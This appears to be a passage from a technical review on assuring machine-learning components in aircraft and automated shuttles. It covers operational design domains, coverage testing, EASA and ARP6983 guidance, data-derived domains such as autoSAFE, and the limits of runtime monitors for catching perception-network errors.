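The test data came from the researchers' earlier work and contained 1.97 million rows, but it still left most of the ODD untested, so a developer should not infer coverage from the size of a dataset. The constraints later removed more than two-thirds of the combinations the data did cover. The low coverage is not evidence against VerticalCAS, because the researchers had not designed the earlier scenarios to cover the ODD.

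Stefani and colleagues conclude that the 60% reduction preserves every safety-relevant combination. Even if the constraints do preserve them, the much larger reduction made before the constraints were applied depended on asking a narrower question. Covering all 76,416 combinations would still leave out encounters with a climbing or descending intruder, which are within the original ODD. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept and explain how to adapt the altitude limit for an intruder that also changes height.

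In this method, "complete coverage" means that every remaining combination contains at least one data point, even if the model gives the wrong advice at every one of those points. Stefani and colleagues call coverage "necessary but not sufficient" for safety and recommend combining it with tests of the model's behaviour. They borrow from software testing the point that running faulty code reveals the fault only if the fault disturbs the program's internal state and the disturbance reaches the output.

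The method also measures coverage of the inputs rather than of the model's internal representation. A network may represent two different situations almost identically, or two similar ones very differently. Coverage also cannot show that the ODD lacks a parameter, which is how novelty data arise. To find such gaps, EASA relies on experts to review whether the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies are correct and complete.

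A type test also uses few specimens, often only one, but the specimen has to pass. To make the case for a verified domain, developers would need a comparable result for each combination. For example, about 300 random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate in one combination is below 1%. Covering all 76,416 combinations would take about 23 million tests, roughly twelve times the number of rows in the existing dataset. This may be practical for a collision-avoidance system that developers can test in simulation.

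The shuttle is a harder case because one combination of ODD parameters, such as daylight, light rain and a speed of 10 miles per hour, includes an enormous variety of streets, clothes and shadows. EASA acknowledges that it is impossible to codify all the backgrounds that might appear in images. Developers could still run 300 tests in each combination, but the result would apply only to the mix of scenes they sampled from. The case for a verified domain is therefore stronger for systems with a few numerical inputs than for those that depend on cameras.

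### The state of the aviation guidance

EASA is still developing its rules. The second issue of the concept paper dates from March 2024, and the first formal proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI dates from 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act, and the work is based on the second issue under EASA's terms of reference. Bailey (2025) reported that the agency planned a further proposal in 2026 to bring the general framework into the regulations for particular areas of aviation.

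EASA published a proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI, and advanced automation in which the human may be remote or absent.

SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that develops aviation standards, are also writing a joint standard for systems that contain machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. According to their presentation to US regulators, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments to address, and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with publication due on 31 December 2026 and supporting information to follow in June 2027.

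The two efforts differ on whether a model has a failure rate. The 2025 presentation describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, and treats only the supporting hardware as subject to random failure. EASA expects performance measurements to provide a cautious estimate of how often each type of model failure will occur, at least where the safety assessment needs numbers. An argument that sets a limit on joint failures in each condition needs such estimates.

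Both efforts also restrict how critical a learned component may be. Aviation assigns development assurance levels according to the severity of a failure, with A the strictest. EASA will initially accept no learned components with items at level A or B, and the draft standard also stops at level C. Under existing practice, designers can sometimes assign a lower level to independent items that back each other up, but EASA does not allow this reduction for items within a machine learning constituent. Aviation regulators do not yet trust a verified domain with functions as critical as those covered by 10 CFR 50.49, which applies to equipment that a nuclear plant relies on in its most severe design basis accidents.

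## The view that a written domain does not bound a model's failures

The case for a verified domain assumes that a written list of conditions can mark out the situations in which a network works. This is rarely disputed for a pressure transmitter and a temperature limit, but there are at least four reasons to doubt it for learned components. Fully answering one of them would still leave the others.

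### People and models divide the world differently

Ryan and McDermid begin with an ordinary physical limit, such as a temperature range. Engineers can build each part to work in that range, and a simple sensor can detect when the temperature leaves it. A human operator understands the limit much as the designers did, and can act when the system goes beyond it.

They argue that none of this carries over to machine learning. A network that processes camera images receives arrays of numbers, and its training determines which patterns lead to which output. Its real domain is the set of arrays it handles correctly, and the limits of that set need not match the limits of "daylight" or "light rain". For example, the object detector YOLOv5 labelled a piece of street art as a bus, and no limit on weather or lighting would have excluded that wall. They also cite the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona,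 in 2018, when an automated car hit a woman pushing a bicycle. People recognise someone pushing a bicycle at once, but the system kept changing its classification and lost track of her path each time.

Abrecht and colleagues similarly distinguish the ODD, which describes how often certain weather, roads and road users occur, from the distribution of pixels that a network receives from a particular sensor. Different sensors often operate in the same conditions but produce different pixel distributions. The shuttle's two networks therefore share a written domain that corresponds only loosely to the different data each receives. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a 2026 paper on vision-based landing, adds that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the domain. If so, the written description is likely to be least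 complete where learned components are most useful.

Ryan and McDermid conclude that a tighter ODD, more edge cases and more training data will at best "plug a few more holes", and may create false confidence. They would still use the human description of the domain to design the network. Developers would then examine the trained model to find where it actually works, and pass the gaps to the safety engineers. More training would be worthwhile only for a serious gap that no other measure handles better. They also warn against assuming that conditions difficult for people, such as fog or rain, must be difficult for a network.

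Tests by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) suggest that, conversely, something that helps people can make a machine fail. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three 2023 cars at 25 miles per hour towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road in the dark. In some runs the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, which help drivers recognise a person's movement. The Honda and the Mazda did not slow down when the dummy wore the strips, whatever the street lighting. When the dummy wore plain black and the crosswalk was lit to the recommended level, they cut their speed by 39% and 84% respectively, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

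Somebody writing an ODD would probably have listed reflective clothing as an easy condition. However, these were tests of whole braking systems, and nobody knows why the two cars failed. Kidd and Spivey suggest either the hardware was insufficient or the detection algorithms were too brittle. The third car, a Subaru, hit the dummy only once. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports that cars in tests by the motoring organisation AAA avoided 60% of night-time impacts in 2025, up from none in 2019, but the effect of high-visibility clothing still ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

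The best reply is that a test does not require the network to share anyone's categories. Three hundred random trials in light rain without a failure would support the same 1% limit as before, however the network represents rain internally. But that limit applies only to the average pedestrian. Suppose that one pedestrian in 2,000 wears reflective strips and that both networks always miss them. The chance that 300 random trials include no such pedestrian is

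(1 − 1/2,000)^300 ≈ 0.86.

The developers would probably never notice the problem, and their 1% limit could still be correct. But neither channel would protect a road worker wearing reflective strips.

Some errors do follow human categories. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), a vehicle detector found fewer objects in fog than in clear weather and fewer still in rain, and was least stable at night. It may also be possible to derive the domain from the model, as Ryan and McDermid propose. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) derives a human-readable ODD from the conditions in which an object detector performed reliably on its training data. Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible their approach is, because someone has to translate the model's internal representation into terms that safety engineers can use, and retraining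 could change the resulting domain. A written domain still seems to be a useful first description of where a network works, but a poor guarantee that the network works everywhere in that domain.

### A parameter can be missing

Even if people and networks divided the world in the same way, an ODD might list too few parameters. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of their take-off model, whose ODD has only two parameters, Mach number and altitude. The designers left out air temperature, either because they ignored its effect or because they assumed the aircraft would always fly in conditions like those in the training data.

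The speed of sound rises with the square root of the absolute temperature, so an aircraft at the same true airspeed has a lower Mach number on a hot day. In the example, the aircraft is at 14,000 feet and the model should respond as it would for Mach 0.3, but it gives the response for Mach 0.225. Both values are well inside the ODD. The size of the error is only illustrative. At that altitude, air 30°C warmer than standard would lower Mach 0.3 to about 0.28, and reaching 0.225 through temperature alone would require air at about 190°C. But a smaller error would arise in the same way and could still matter during take-off.

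A check of the stated parameters, Mach number and altitude, cannot reveal the problem because it must give the same result for any two take-offs that share those values. If it rejected the hot take-off, it would also reject an ordinary one on a cool day. Narrower limits would not help, and neither would having test data in every box of Mach number and altitude, because all of that data could come from cool weather.

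Kaakai and colleagues treat this as almost true by definition. If developers could detect novelty data during operation, they would already have made the relevant feature a parameter, and the data would no longer be novelty.

A related problem is inlier data, which lie inside the ODD only because of a mistake in handling the data, such as an altitude of 20,000 feet that a scaling error turned into 2,000. Inliers differ from novelty points, which are correct measurements of an incompletely described situation.

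Kaakai and colleagues suggest catching inliers by cross-checking dissimilar inputs. For instance, a second channel with its own altitude source would probably disagree with a channel whose altitude input has a scaling error. But two redundant models that both lack the air temperature may give the same wrong response, and an engineer could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation.

Defenders of the comparison can point out that environmental qualification has also missed parameters, such as smoke. Kaakai and colleagues also offer some remedies. Developers can search more rigorously for parameters during design and revise the ODD when tests or service data reveal a gap. During operation, a monitor can switch to another function if the model's output goes outside its permitted range, but a wrong output that looks plausible would still get through.

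Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to list every relevant property of a road scene, but they have a more general answer. Developers can use the ODD to plan where and when to collect data, and let unspecified details vary at random. A year of take-offs from many airports would include hot days even if nobody had thought of temperature, and testing would reveal the model's errors on those days. This seems a good answer for the take-off model, which, like the transmitter, has a few physical inputs. It is less convincing for the shuttle's cameras, because even a year of street images would contain few examples of many unusual details.

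### Words like "light rain" have no fixed edge

The shuttle's ODD does have a parameter for rain, but the permitted value is "light rain". The American Meteorological Society's glossary defines rain as light up to 2.5 millimetres per hour and heavy above 7.6. iHydro Sarawak (2026), the flood-monitoring site of the Malaysian state of Sarawak, counts 0.5 to 10 millimetres in an hour as light. In rain of 8 millimetres per hour, the shuttle could therefore be inside its domain on the Sarawak scale but outside it on the American one, which classes that rain as heavy.

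The difference could matter for safety. *GSRAIN* (2026) adds physically calibrated rain to simulated driving scenes. In one scenario, another vehicle cut in ahead of the automated car, and collisions occurred at rainfall rates of 8.5 and 12.0 millimetres per hour, the lower of which counts as "light" in Sarawak.

The obvious reply is to define the domain with numbers. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), a framework for farm machinery, calls for clear boundaries instead of "fuzzy" ones. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) recommends attributes such as rain intensity or fog density because they allow precise limits. If the shuttle's ODD permitted rain up to 2.5 millimetres per hour, any engineer could test to the same limit, and a rain gauge could show whether the rain exceeded it.

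The same rainfall rate can produce different camera images, because the rate measures only how much water reaches the ground. A drop with half the diameter holds one-eighth of the water, so the same rate requires eight times as many drops. Each small drop blocks a quarter of the area that a large one does, so the drops falling through the camera's view have twice the total cross-section. Small drops also fall more slowly, so more of them are in the air at any moment. This helps explain why drizzle, whose drops are generally under half a millimetre across, reduces visibility much more than light rain does, as the American Meteorological Society notes. Water on the lens or glare from a wet road can degrade the image further without any change in the rate.

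Test facilities have trouble even producing rain at the intended rate. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements at CARISSMA, a German test site with artificial rain, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 millimetres per hour produced averages of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2. A developer who relied on the highest setting would believe that a network had passed in rain about 60% heavier than it really was.

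Xia and colleagues show how much work a better description takes. They measured artificial rain at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and compared the drops' sizes and speeds with those in about 10,000 samples of real rain. They also checked whether a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, responded as it does in real rain. They then gave each path through the test area an equivalent rainfall rate, an uncertainty range and a realism score. One of the two best paths had an equivalent rate of 8.28 ± 0.34 millimetres per hour and a realism score of 0.46.

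Measured limits therefore make some boundaries much sharper, but developers have to choose a quantity that reflects what the sensor receives. For the shuttle, visibility is probably a better choice than rainfall rate because it puts drizzle, rain and fog on one scale, though it would not account for a drop of water on the lens. The developers could leave a margin, for example by testing the networks in rain of 5 millimetres per hour and keeping the shuttle off the road above 2.5. That would work only if less rain were always easier for the networks.

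### There may be no worst case to test

Hardware tests often rely on the same assumption. If f(s) is the probability of failure at stress s, and f never falls as the stress rises, then

f(s) ≤ f(s_max) for every stress s up to s_max.

This is why one severe test can qualify a transmitter for milder accidents. The same inference doesn't hold for a trained network, which can work at both extremes of a range and fail at a value in between. Testing only the extremes would miss that failure.

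The braking tests include cases of this kind. IIHS published the average reduction in speed for each car with low beams and three levels of light on the crosswalk, in lux, the unit of illumination:

| Car and clothing | No added light | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mazda, black clothing | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Mazda, white clothing | 38% | 33% | 32% |
| Honda, white clothing | 0% | 95% | 62% |
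| Subaru, reflective strips | 100% | 82% | 100% |

More light helped the Mazda when the dummy wore black, but not when it wore white. The Honda did best at the middle light level. The Subaru is the clearest example of the problem, because it stopped in full darkness and in the brightest light but hit the dummy at 10 lux. That was a single run, so the result could easily be chance.

A much larger experiment, reported by Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) in *VLM-RobustBench*, gives a better idea of how common such reversals are. They tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 42 kinds of image degradation at low, medium and high severity, and counted a reversal whenever a stronger level did less harm than a weaker one. This happened in 30.2% of cases on MMBench, a benchmark that depends heavily on the images, and in 56.1% on MMMU-Pro, which depends more on reasoning.

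If severity had no connection with harm, the three results would come in random order and five in six cases (83%) would be violations. Severity therefore helps predict harm, but not reliably enough for a test at high severity to replace tests at lower severities. Some of the violations probably mean little, because most low-severity degradations changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point, and a single question was worth 0.1 to 0.2 points. Removing the images from MMMU-Pro lowered the models' accuracy by only 11.9 points on average, compared with 46.7 on MMBench, which leaves less of an effect to measure.

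The results for glass blur, which distorts an image as textured glass would, are harder to explain away. The InternVL family of models lost 9.8 points on MMBench at low severity, 8.3 at medium and 7.1 at high, and the Qwen family's losses also shrank as severity rose. Other degradations did more harm at higher severity, as an engineer would expect. With upsampling, a way of resizing an image, the InternVL models lost 3.8, 17.6 and 30.6 points. The average harm over all 42 degradations also rose steadily with severity on both benchmarks.

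Individual answers can change in both directions while the average stays steady. At high severity on MMBench, 6.3% of answers went from right to wrong and 1.8% went from wrong to right. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern and attributes it to unstable predictions. Stronger corruption did more damage to answers that had been right, but it also moved some wrong ones towards the correct option. Similarly, the shuttle's networks could miss more pedestrians overall as the rain grew heavier, yet miss someone in light rain whom they would have detected in a downpour.

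The evidence on weather better supports the comparison with hardware. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 image classifiers on generated pictures in which snow, fog or an artistic style gradually increased. Failures built up gradually with snow, whereas with a cartoon style most occurred around one level. In a separate comparison, one classifier stayed at about 95% accuracy in mild weather and then declined, most steeply in fog. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) also found that dense fog and low light, combined with objects blocking the view, significantly worsened detection.

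A test at the severe end can still mislead. Dünkel and colleagues found that the ranking of classifiers sometimes changed with severity, so a network that outperforms another in a harsh test may do worse than it in ordinary use. In *GSRAIN*, detectors generally became less confident as the simulated rain grew heavier, but one misclassified a nearby truck as a car, and its confidence in that wrong answer increased with the rain.

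Some reversals may come from a badly chosen measure of severity. Xia and colleagues describe an experiment in which a lidar received fewer reflections from a target as artificial rain increased, but the number partly recovered at 120 millimetres per hour. The experimenters had changed the nozzles between levels, which changed the size and distribution of the drops. The heaviest rain may not have been the most severe condition for the sensor, and the reversal might disappear with a better measure.

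Hardware does not always follow the simple rule either, as the synergistic effects of heat and humidity show. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Aging of XLPE Nuclear Cable Insulation* (2020) notes that the effects of heat and radiation on cable insulation do not simply add up, which complicates predictions from tests that apply them one after the other. A milder condition can even do more damage. A Pacific Northwest National Laboratory report (2023) examines the concern that qualification tests, which deliver radiation quickly, may underestimate the damage from the lower dose rates in service. *Investigation of Inverse Temperature Effects During Thermal-Radiation Aging of Semicrystalline Cable Insulation* (Ni, Sriraman and colleagues, 2023) describes materials that lose mechanical durability faster under radiation at low temperatures than at high ones.

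These exceptions weaken the contrast but do not remove it. Engineers can look for a physical cause in a particular type of insulation and adjust the test for it. Network developers usually have to find reversals by experiment, testing several levels of each parameter rather than only the highest. If performance declines steadily as rain or fog increases, they have some reason to test severe conditions more heavily. Clothing has no order from mild to severe, since reflective strips are neither a stronger nor a weaker version of a white sweatshirt, so developers have no extreme to test and no direction in which to add a margin.

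## The view that the domain must be derived from data and monitored

Developers can use a written ODD as a first draft even if it has gaps, and correct it using recorded data and the trained model. A runtime monitor then enforces the corrected domain.

### Building a domain from records

Christensen and colleagues published a method for deriving an ODD from data in January 2026 and have since revised it. Their software, autoSAFE, starts from records of the conditions in which a system has operated. For the shuttle, one record might hold the light level, rainfall rate and speed at a single moment.

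Developers supply records of conditions that belong in the domain and, if they have any, records of conditions they know are outside it. They also state how finely each sensor measures, so the software can merge records that are practically identical. Otherwise a shuttle waiting at a stop for ten minutes would add hundreds of copies of the same conditions and distort the result.

The simplest way to turn these records into a domain would be to draw the smallest shape without dents or holes around them, known as the convex hull. But the convex hull also includes any gap between the records, even one where operation is impossible or unsafe. autoSAFE instead places a smooth bump, called a kernel, over each record. For conditions x, the kernel of record i has the value

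a_i(x) = exp[−½ × Σ_k ((x_k − x_ik) ÷ w_ik)²],

where k runs over the parameters, x_ik is the value of parameter k in the record, and w_ik is the width of the kernel. The value is 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 further away. The software combines all N kernels into one score, the affinity:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − a_1(x)) × (1 − a_2(x)) × … × (1 − a_N(x)).

If two nearby records each give a value of 0.6, for example, the affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84.

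The widths come from the data. Apart from a tiny lower limit, with the default settings,

w_ik² = d² × ln N × exp(−d_ik ÷ d),

where d is the median distance from a record to its nearest neighbour, and d_ik is the distance from record i to its own nearest neighbour along parameter k. With 1,000 records, a kernel is about 1.6d wide if d_ik equals d, but only 0.2d wide if d_ik is five times as large. An isolated record therefore adds little to the domain.

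The software then checks the records from outside the domain. If the affinity at any of them exceeds a chosen limit, the software shrinks the kernel that contributes most and checks again. Christensen and colleagues prove that this process always ends.

Finally, conditions count as inside the domain if their affinity reaches a threshold. To set it, developers hold back some in-domain records and decide what share of in-domain conditions they are willing to reject. With 999 held-back records and a limit of 10%, the threshold is the 100th-lowest affinity among them. A new record from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among them, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10%.

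### Guarantees and experiments

The method comes with several mathematical guarantees, each with its own conditions.

| Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|
| The same records give the same domain in any order | Settings stay fixed, and computer rounding can still cause tiny differences |
| A change of units does not change the domain | The software first rescales every parameter in a consistent way |
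| Every record marked as outside stays outside | Applies only to the recorded points |
| The domain rejects at most the chosen share of future in-domain records | Future records and held-back records are interchangeable samples from one source |
| The volume of the mismatch with the true domain shrinks to zero as records accumulate | Records are independent and evenly spread over a bounded region with a regular boundary and at least two parameters, with no adjustment for outside records |

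The shuttle would probably not meet the last two conditions. Its records would cluster in common weather rather than spread evenly, and records from one summer are not interchangeable with those from the next winter. The limit on rejections also does nothing to prevent the more dangerous error of accepting conditions that should be outside the domain. The proofs limit how far the derived domain can extend beyond the true one, but not how often a system will operate in that margin.

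Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial domains whose true shape they knew. With 1,000 records from a domain made of two separate discs, the derived and true regions shared 86% of their combined area, compared with 49% for the convex hull. With five parameters and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the method wrongly accepted 86% of test points outside the true domain. With a threshold set from held-back records, it excluded at least 93.6% of outside points across three artificial domains, including the one with five parameters, and the share of inside points it rejected stayed close to the chosen limit.

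They then used records from two experimental collision-avoidance systems, a vertical one like VerticalCAS and a horizontal one that advises pilots to turn. Both already had a written ODD that served as a reference. More than 99% of the test points that the method accepted were inside the written ODD. But with a rejection limit of 10%, it accepted only 59% of the points inside the written ODD for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recorded states did not cover the rest.

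More records of the same kind would not have helped. At the most permissive threshold, the vertical system's result was practically the same with 5,000 records as with all 622,110. In this case the method mainly showed where the data failed to cover the written ODD, rather than correcting the ODD itself. Developers can still use that information to improve domain coverage.

In another test, the researchers created a hole in the domain by excluding encounters in which the two aircraft were within 300 feet vertically and eight seconds of their closest approach. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points in that region, and autoSAFE accepted 4.2%. AutoSAFE's rate fell to 0.55% once the researchers marked records from the region as outside the domain.

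### Mapping the data or the model

autoSAFE never runs the network whose domain it describes. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the derived ODD reflects where the data are dense, not which conditions are safe. If the shuttle had driven through a whole winter of low sun, low sun would be inside the domain even if both networks often missed pedestrians in it. The method also cannot use a parameter that nobody recorded, so it does not solve the problem of novelty data.

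Ryan and McDermid would instead examine the trained network and have the monitor keep looking for gaps once the system is in service. Engineers would then have to decide whether the system can tolerate a brief departure from the network's real domain, or even fairly frequent ones. Their proposal comes closer to what a safety engineer needs to know, but it has not been implemented, whereas autoSAFE is working software.

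Developers could try to combine the two by marking the conditions in which a network failed as outside the domain. For a redundant pair, the most useful records would be those on which both networks failed. However, autoSAFE does not allow the same conditions to be both inside and outside, so developers must resolve any conflict beforehand. A camera network would cause many such conflicts, because it might detect one pedestrian and miss another in the same light rain at the same speed. Excluding those conditions could remove much of the domain, but keeping them would hide the failures.

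In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) present a method that takes failures into account, using a self-parking car as their example. They start with a hazard analysis to find conditions that could lead to a collision with a pedestrian, and set initial limits by hand. They then refine these limits with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no rules that software learns from simulated drives. During operation, a statistical model combines the measured conditions with evidence about the network and its data to estimate how likely the network is to work correctly.

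An expert needs to review the learned rules. One covers fairly fast driving in heavy rain. If its fog values are visibility in metres, as elsewhere in the work, the rule keeps the car inside its domain when visibility is below about 2,600 metres and excludes it when the air is clearer. The rule might reflect how the trained network actually behaves, since such networks can behave in surprising ways, but it might also come from having too few simulated drives in those conditions.

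### Three kinds of monitor

A corrected domain protects the shuttle only if something detects when the shuttle has left it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates different causes of detection failure with a traffic-sign detector for European roads. The detector may miss a Chinese sign because the sign is outside its ODD, or a rare European sign, which is inside the ODD, because the training images contain too few examples. The way developers trained the network may also prevent it from learning a sign.

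*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* proposes a different monitor for each of these problems:

- An ODD monitor checks stated parameters such as position or speed, usually with sensors other than the camera. It mostly follows explicit rules, which engineers can verify.
- An input monitor checks whether an image resembles the training data. Its usual name is an out-of-distribution detector.
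- An output monitor looks for signs of error in the network's internal values or its final answer. The paper's term for this is out-of-model-scope monitoring.

Researchers also use the term "out-of-distribution detector" for many methods that examine a network's internal values, though these would be output monitors in this scheme. The distinction matters for redundancy because one input monitor can serve both of the shuttle's networks, while an output monitor has to fit a particular network.

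Companies that buy a network may be unable to build every kind of monitor for it. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) notes that these companies often have no access to the network's training data or internal values. They can still check the stated ODD parameters and the network's final outputs.

### The runway experiment

The same April 2026 paper tests all three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The researchers began with 12,212 synthetic training images and found that only 64% were inside the ODD they had written. They removed the images outside it, trained the network on 6,410 of the remaining images, which showed 22 runways, and kept the rest for validation. The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways.

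The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and orientation against the permitted approach path. It did not check weather or lighting, because the dataset lacked that information. The input monitor measured brightness, saturation, edges and a statistic related to visual complexity, and rejected an image if any of the four was outside its usual range in the training data. The output monitor compared values from the network's last layer with those from correct detections during training.

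The researchers counted a false detection, a missed runway or a poorly placed outline as an error. For each monitor, they measured the errors it caught, the errors it missed and the correctly handled images it rejected, all as shares of the whole test set. The last column of the table follows from these three figures.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
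|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Output | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and output | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors. They caught mostly different ones, so the researchers regard the three kinds as complementary. But they also rejected so many good images that the network was not much more reliable on what remained:

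10.5 ÷ (100 − 9.7 − 31.1) ≈ 17.7%.

The three monitors caught errors on 9.7% of all images, while rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught errors on about 8.2%. The output monitor was the most selective and caught nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would have.

These figures slightly understate the ODD monitor's performance, because it is designed to reject images from outside the approach path even if the network could handle them. The input monitor was also deliberately simple.

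In another test, the researchers added blur, fog, noise or extra brightness to the images. The aircraft's position data stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not have detected the change. With mild noise, the input monitor caught every error, but it did so by rejecting 99.8% of all images, most of which the network had handled correctly. With a moderate blur resembling frosted glass, it caught errors on 6% of images and missed them on 33%. The output monitor did worst on the heaviest noise, when the network was wrong on 82% of images and the monitor caught errors on fewer than 5%.

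The researchers conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

### Errors on ordinary images

An input monitor has little to detect when a network fails on an image much like those in its training data. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested whether monitors could pick out the ordinary photographs in which a widely used object detector had missed at least one person.

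AUROC measures the probability that the monitor assigns a higher alarm score to a random image with a missed person than to a random image without one, so guessing would score 50%. On ordinary images, three standard out-of-distribution methods scored between 52.5% and 54.3%, barely better than guessing at finding failures. Two of them reached 66% and 69% on unusual images such as sketches, tattoos and scenes in bad weather.

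Zimmermann and colleagues then trained a monitor on examples of the detector's successes and failures. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of a separate, general-purpose vision network and treats disagreement as a warning. It scored 92.9% on ordinary images and 80.3% on unusual ones.

They also measured what share of the people in accepted images the detector had found, with the monitor set to give false alarms on 5% of safe images. The new monitor raised this share from 64.3% to 84.5%, while the three standard methods reached at most 65.5%. The new monitor had an advantage over the standard methods, which had learned only from successes, but a simpler monitor trained on the same labelled failures reached only 69.1%. The benefit was smaller in rain, snow and fog, where the new monitor raised the share from 66.1% to 71.4%.

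Standard methods fail partly because they rely on what the network has learned. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. A common detector based on the network's internal values scored an AUROC of only 53.7%. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so its internal values for the two were very similar.

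The problem persisted in larger networks trained on far more varied images. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on these networks' internal values for both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that a real monitor would not have. The classifier still could not fully separate the two on difficult datasets. They conclude that a monitor that uses only these values cannot avoid some errors.

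Networks can be wrong with high confidence, as *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) points out, so a network's own confidence is not a reliable substitute for monitoring the domain. Checking input features one at a time can also miss failures. In *XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction* (2026), a model for managing computing resources failed on inputs whose features differed systematically from the training data, but no single feature was enough to detect the failures.

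### The monitor as a shared cause

A monitor can have the same blind spot as the networks it protects. Suppose the shuttle's two networks both miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and tests show that a monitor flags 90% of the failures of a single network. A designer might expect one undetected joint failure in 10,000 pedestrians. The correct calculation is

P(both miss, no alarm) = P(both miss) × P(no alarm, given that both miss).

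If the training data contained few small children, both networks might miss them, and a monitor trained on the same data might not detect the failure. If the monitor flagged only 20% of these joint failures, one pedestrian in 1,250 would be missed without an alarm.

A monitor can be useful even if it shares training data with the network it monitors. Zimmermann and colleagues trained their monitor on the same image collection as the detector, and it still found most failures, perhaps because the second vision network had learned differently. But the test images for their main result also came from that collection. Both their study and the runway experiment monitored only one network, so neither shows how well a monitor detects joint failures.

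Placing two channels behind one monitor also creates a common cause of failure. If the monitor misses an exit from the domain, both networks continue operating in conditions that nobody has verified. If it blocks an image by mistake, the shuttle loses both channels. Separate monitors help only if their errors differ. Two ODD monitors that read the same rain gauge still share a point of failure, like the emergency shutdown valves that all depended on one hydraulic unit.

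*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) cites a requirement in IEC 61508-2 for sufficient independence between a learned component and its safety monitor. Engineers have to look for shared causes that could make both fail, and for failures that could spread from one to the other. With a redundant pair, it would make sense to extend that analysis to both networks and every monitor.

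Frequent alarms are another weakness. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) notes that a monitor that rejects every input makes a network perfectly safe but useless. The shuttle can usually stop in response to a false alarm, which an aircraft in flight cannot do, although stopping could be dangerous on a level crossing.

The region that Christensen and colleagues excluded in their collision-avoidance test shows how serious this could be. They chose it to test the mathematics, not as a real limit. But if a monitor switched the system off there, the pilots would lose its advice when another aircraft was within 300 feet vertically and eight seconds from its closest approach. Excluding a condition from an ODD does not prevent it from occurring. Even a correct alarm is useful only if it leaves enough time to act, as the 2024 work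 on forecasting safety violations also stresses.

### Output checks, other inputs and simpler fallbacks

A monitor can check a network's outputs without having to recognise a bad input. Kaakai and colleagues suggest checking that outputs fall within an expected range. For object detectors, a monitor can also check the size and position of each detection and whether objects suddenly appear or vanish. These checks work best when the engineer knows what the output should look like, as during a landing, when the image should contain a runway. They are less useful on a street, which may normally be empty, so if both networks miss a pedestrian from the start, the monitor has no suspicious output to check.

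The shuttle could compare its cameras with a distance sensor and treat any large object that the sensor detects but the camera networks have not reported as a possible failure. This would catch many failures caused by glare or unfamiliar clothing, if the comparison does not rely on another network with the same gaps. It would also cause more unnecessary stops, for instance for a pile of boxes.

Kaakai and colleagues also list switching to a function without machine learning as an option for inputs outside the domain. Such a fallback needs its own source of information. In the parking system described by Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, the emergency brake operates when the learned object detector finds an obstacle at a critical distance, so it does not operate if the detector misses a pedestrian.

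The shuttle could have a simple brake that stops it whenever a distance sensor detects anything within range. If the shuttle took half a second to react and braked at a moderate 3 metres per second squared, it would need about 6 metres to stop from 10 miles per hour and 18 metres from 20. A short-range sensor might therefore be enough only at low speed.

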